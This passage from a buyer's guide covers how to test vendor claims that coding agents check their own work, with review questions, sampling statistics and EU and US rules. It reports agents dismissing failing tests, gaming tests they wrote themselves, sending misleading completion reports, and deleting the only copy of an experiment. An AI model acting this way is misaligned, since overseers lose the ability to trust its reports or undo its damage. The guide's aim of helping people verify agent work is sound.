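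5. How long were the sessions, and does the agent recheck earlier work? Agents that handle single requests well often fail on long chains of them. Look for results broken down by the number of dependent tasks, and for a statement of which earlier features the agent tests again after each change. "Works on its own for 30 hours" describes how long the agent runs, not whether the result is right.

6. Who wrote the tests? In BOBA-Bench, work that had passed the agent's latest test run was wrong almost as often as work in general. The best answer is that the tests come from the customer, or from someone who had the request but not the code, and that the agent can't change them. The vendor should also know how often work that passes the agent's own tests fails the outside ones. "It runs thousands of tests" gives only a quantity.

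7. What happens when a check fails? Agents often dismiss a failing test as unrelated to their work. The vendor should describe what the agent is told, how many attempts it gets, how often the repair works, how often it breaks something else, and when a person hears about it. Cuadron and Gupta propose a demanding standard: an agent fit to be left alone should repair a mistake in one attempt when told only that verification failed. If the agent uses subagents, they recommend sending the verdict to the subagents directly. Repairs also cost money, since one attempt after each failed request added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. "The agent heals itself" answers none of this.

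8. Does anyone compare the agent's reports with its logs, and can the customer have the logs? Four in five incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench came with a misleading report. A sufficient answer gives the share of reports containing unsupported claims and offers an export of the complete logs. The export should include the subagents' records, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect separately because coding tools store them in different ways. A dashboard of summaries written by the agent is no substitute.

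9. Who ran the evaluation, and on which versions of the model and harness? Models from the same company can work quite differently. Claude Sonnet 5 handed work to subagents in 61 of 100 reviews, while Opus 5 apparently doesn't do so unless asked. The vendor should name the evaluator, the date, the exact versions and the settings. Cuadron and Gupta go further and publish their tests, logs and grading software so that others can repeat the work. "Internal testing of our latest model" gives a reviewer nothing to repeat.

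10. Who can stop or reverse the work? In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment and still completed its task. The vendor should list the actions that need a person's approval and show that somebody has tried the stop function and restored a backup the agent couldn't reach. "There is always a human in the loop" is evasive if it doesn't say who that is, what they see and what they can undo.

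Few vendors will be able to answer all ten questions. "We have not measured that" is a more useful answer than a percentage without a definition, because the customer then knows what to test.

### "Catches 95% of its own errors"

Suppose three vendors each say their agent catches 95% of its own errors. The table shows what this could mean for every 1,000 changes, assuming the agent correctly repairs every error it catches. The numbers are invented.

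| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that are wrong at first | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong changes the vendor knows about | 60 | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong changes the agent catches | 57 | 380 | 190 |
| Wrong changes the customer receives | 3 | 20 | 210 |

All three claims are correct by the vendors' own counts, but Vendor C's customer receives 70 times as many errors as Vendor A's. Vendor B's agent makes more mistakes than Vendor A's. Vendor C counted only the errors that appeared in its logs or in customer complaints, so it left out most of the errors nobody noticed.

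Two more numbers are missing: the share of caught errors the agent repairs and the share of correct work the check rejects. If repairs work two times out of three, Vendor A's customer receives 22 wrong changes instead of 3, unless the agent reports the failed repairs. If the check rejects 30% of the 940 correct changes, the agent starts 282 needless repairs, each of which could damage working code.

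### An acceptance test

A customer can avoid most of these unknowns by measuring the error rate in the work that the agent submits as finished. First, the customer and the vendor agree in writing on what counts as an error and which model, harness version and settings the test covers. The agent then works on real requests for a month or two. Finally, someone picks 300 changes at random from all those that the agent's own check accepted.

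For each of the 300, a checker who has the request but hasn't seen the agent's report decides whether the change does what the customer asked. The checker uses tests or calculations that the agent didn't supply. Some checks require no programming, such as the shop's owner comparing a monthly total with the accounts.

The sample must come from the whole list. Fifteen projects with twenty changes each also make 300, but one early mistake could cause most of a project's later changes to fail, so the result would depend heavily on which fifteen projects the customer picked.

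If a share p of all accepted changes is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no wrong change is

(1 − p)^300

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 changes is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The chance is even smaller at higher error rates, so an error-free sample of this size shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any error-free sample, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Thirty error-free changes therefore show only that the rate is below about 10%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

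The limit rises quickly when some changes fail.

| Wrong changes among 300 | Measured error rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

With six failures, the best estimate is 2%, and the true rate could plausibly be almost 4%. If the agent made 2,000 accepted changes during the test, about 40 are probably wrong, and the customer has found six of them. The agent still fails the test after those six are repaired, because the sample represents all the changes that nobody checked. After the vendor has improved the agent, the customer needs a new random sample. The parties should also agree on the sample size in advance, since a customer who keeps adding changes until the result looks good will eventually accept some bad agents by chance.

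Even a 1% error rate per change may be too high for long projects. If errors are independent, about 18% of projects with twenty changes would contain at least one.

The checkers can miss errors too. To measure how often, the customer can mix in 20 changes it knows are wrong, without telling the checkers which ones. If the checkers find only half, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 2%, not 1%. At the 39% repair rate of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, the limit would be about 2.5%.

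This test doesn't verify the claim that the agent catches 95% of its errors. Verifying that also requires a sample of the work that the agent's check rejected. Suppose the check rejects 100 of every 1,000 changes and the checkers find that 60 of those 100 were wrong. For the claim to hold, no more than about 3 of the 900 accepted changes can be wrong, a rate of one in 300. Showing that with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 900 accepted changes with no errors. Most customers will find it cheaper to set a limit on errors in accepted work and leave the vendor to prove the 95% claim.

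### When the vendor updates the system

The result applies only to the versions the customer tested. Changing the harness alone can affect it, for example if the new version starts a fresh conversation for each request. A new model may make fewer errors overall but different ones, which the customer's existing checks may miss.

A customer doesn't have to repeat the full test right away after every small update. If the customer checks sixty changes and finds no errors, that rules out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. At many companies, this check would reveal a serious decline within days. Checking ten random changes a week would then produce a new sample of 300 in about seven months. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates to the model, the harness and the settings, because customers may not be able to see them.

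### How much outside checking the work needs

The number of undiscovered errors depends on how often errors occur and how long they stay hidden. An agent that makes 200 changes a week with an error rate of 1% adds two errors a week. If each is found within a day, the system usually contains no more than one. If each takes 60 days to find, as the slowest failure in Wu's personal assistant did, the system contains about 17 at any time, and later work may depend on some of them.

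Damage that nobody can undo needs a check beforehand, however quickly it would show. The table suggests how to combine the two considerations.

| | An error would show within hours | An error could stay hidden for months |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Layout of a web page: let users report problems, and keep the previous version | Monthly sales totals: compare them with the accounts, and check a random sample of other changes |
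| Hard to reverse | Payments or messages to customers: a person approves each batch, with a limit on its size | Deleting records or moving a database: check everything beforehand, and keep a backup the agent can't reach |

A random sample works for the upper row, where the customer can correct the errors it finds, but is not enough for the lower row. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that deletes 500 sets of records would wrongly delete about five, and a sample taken afterwards would only help estimate the loss.

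A task's place in the table can also change over time. A change to a web page is easy to reverse on the day the agent makes it, but much harder to reverse once twenty later changes depend on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The parts of the EU AI Act closest to self-verification concern only high-risk AI systems and do not apply yet. Article 12 covers record-keeping, Article 13 information for deployers (the organisations that use a system), Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy.

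| Article | What it requires of high-risk systems | What a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Complete logs |
| Article 13 | Instructions state the expected accuracy, how the provider measured it, and what may affect it | Error rates, test conditions and known weaknesses |
| Article 14 | People can monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely | A named person with the power to stop the work |
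| Article 15 | The system is appropriately accurate and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle | New results after an update |

None of these articles mentions self-verification. Article 15 comes closest, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". But it allows providers to achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans, so a provider could argue that it complies without showing that the system detects its own mistakes.

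Article 13 is more useful to a reviewer, although it doesn't prescribe a particular measure of accuracy. A vendor could state overall accuracy and leave out how much wrong work its check accepts. But the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. An agent's known tendency to make more mistakes when it builds on its own unchecked work would seem to be such a circumstance. Under Recital 74, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should present performance figures without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals help to interpret the Act but create no duties of their own.

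Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An agent's message that all tests pass could easily encourage this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A customer who wants its staff to check an agent's work properly therefore can't leave this to the vendor and has to give them the time and information they need.

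*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the dates. The four articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A reviewer should ask whether the vendor would treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

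Many coding agents will never be high-risk systems. Classification depends largely on the intended purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas, describing the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), says this is the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. The same agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if sold for general programming but within them if sold for ranking job applicants. The July amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, one of the routes into the high-risk category for regulated products. According to a recital of the amending regulation, a system intended only for user assistance, efficiency or automation has no safety function.

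Some parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, Article 50 has imposed transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require accuracy figures. The Act's AI literacy rule requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. A reviewer could cite this rule when requesting training for the people who approve an agent's work.

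The July amendments also strengthen the European AI Office, part of the Commission. With some exceptions, it alone supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, which seems to include Claude Code and Codex. It can demand access and explanations, inspect premises, and fine companies that answer its requests misleadingly. Those fines don't cover what a vendor tells a customer, so a customer should write the vendor's answers to the ten questions into the contract.

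### NIST guidance and advertising law

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, but customers can refer to it in a contract. Organisations that follow it should document their test sets and metrics, demonstrate performance under conditions similar to actual use, involve assessors who did not build the system, and assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds the risk of confabulation, in which a system confidently presents false content.

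Neither document mentions self-verification or sets a minimum rate at which a system must catch its errors. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, started with the security, identity and interoperability of agents. A vendor's claim to follow NIST guidance therefore doesn't show how well its agent checks itself, but a reviewer can ask for the test records that the framework recommends.

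Advertising rules are more immediately useful because they already apply and cover factual claims about any product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective performance claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it at the time. If a company advertises a certain level of evidence, such as "tests prove", it must have at least that level. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general content.

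When a vendor claims that its system "catches 95% of its own errors," a reviewer can ask what evidence the vendor had when it first published the figure, and whether that evidence came from the kind of work the customer plans to delegate to it.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers, and a separate directive on misleading advertising protects businesses. Under both, courts or authorities can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. Neither directive mentions self-verification or requires a vendor to publish an error rate, so a vendor that says only that its agent "checks its work" has promised very little that anyone could disprove.
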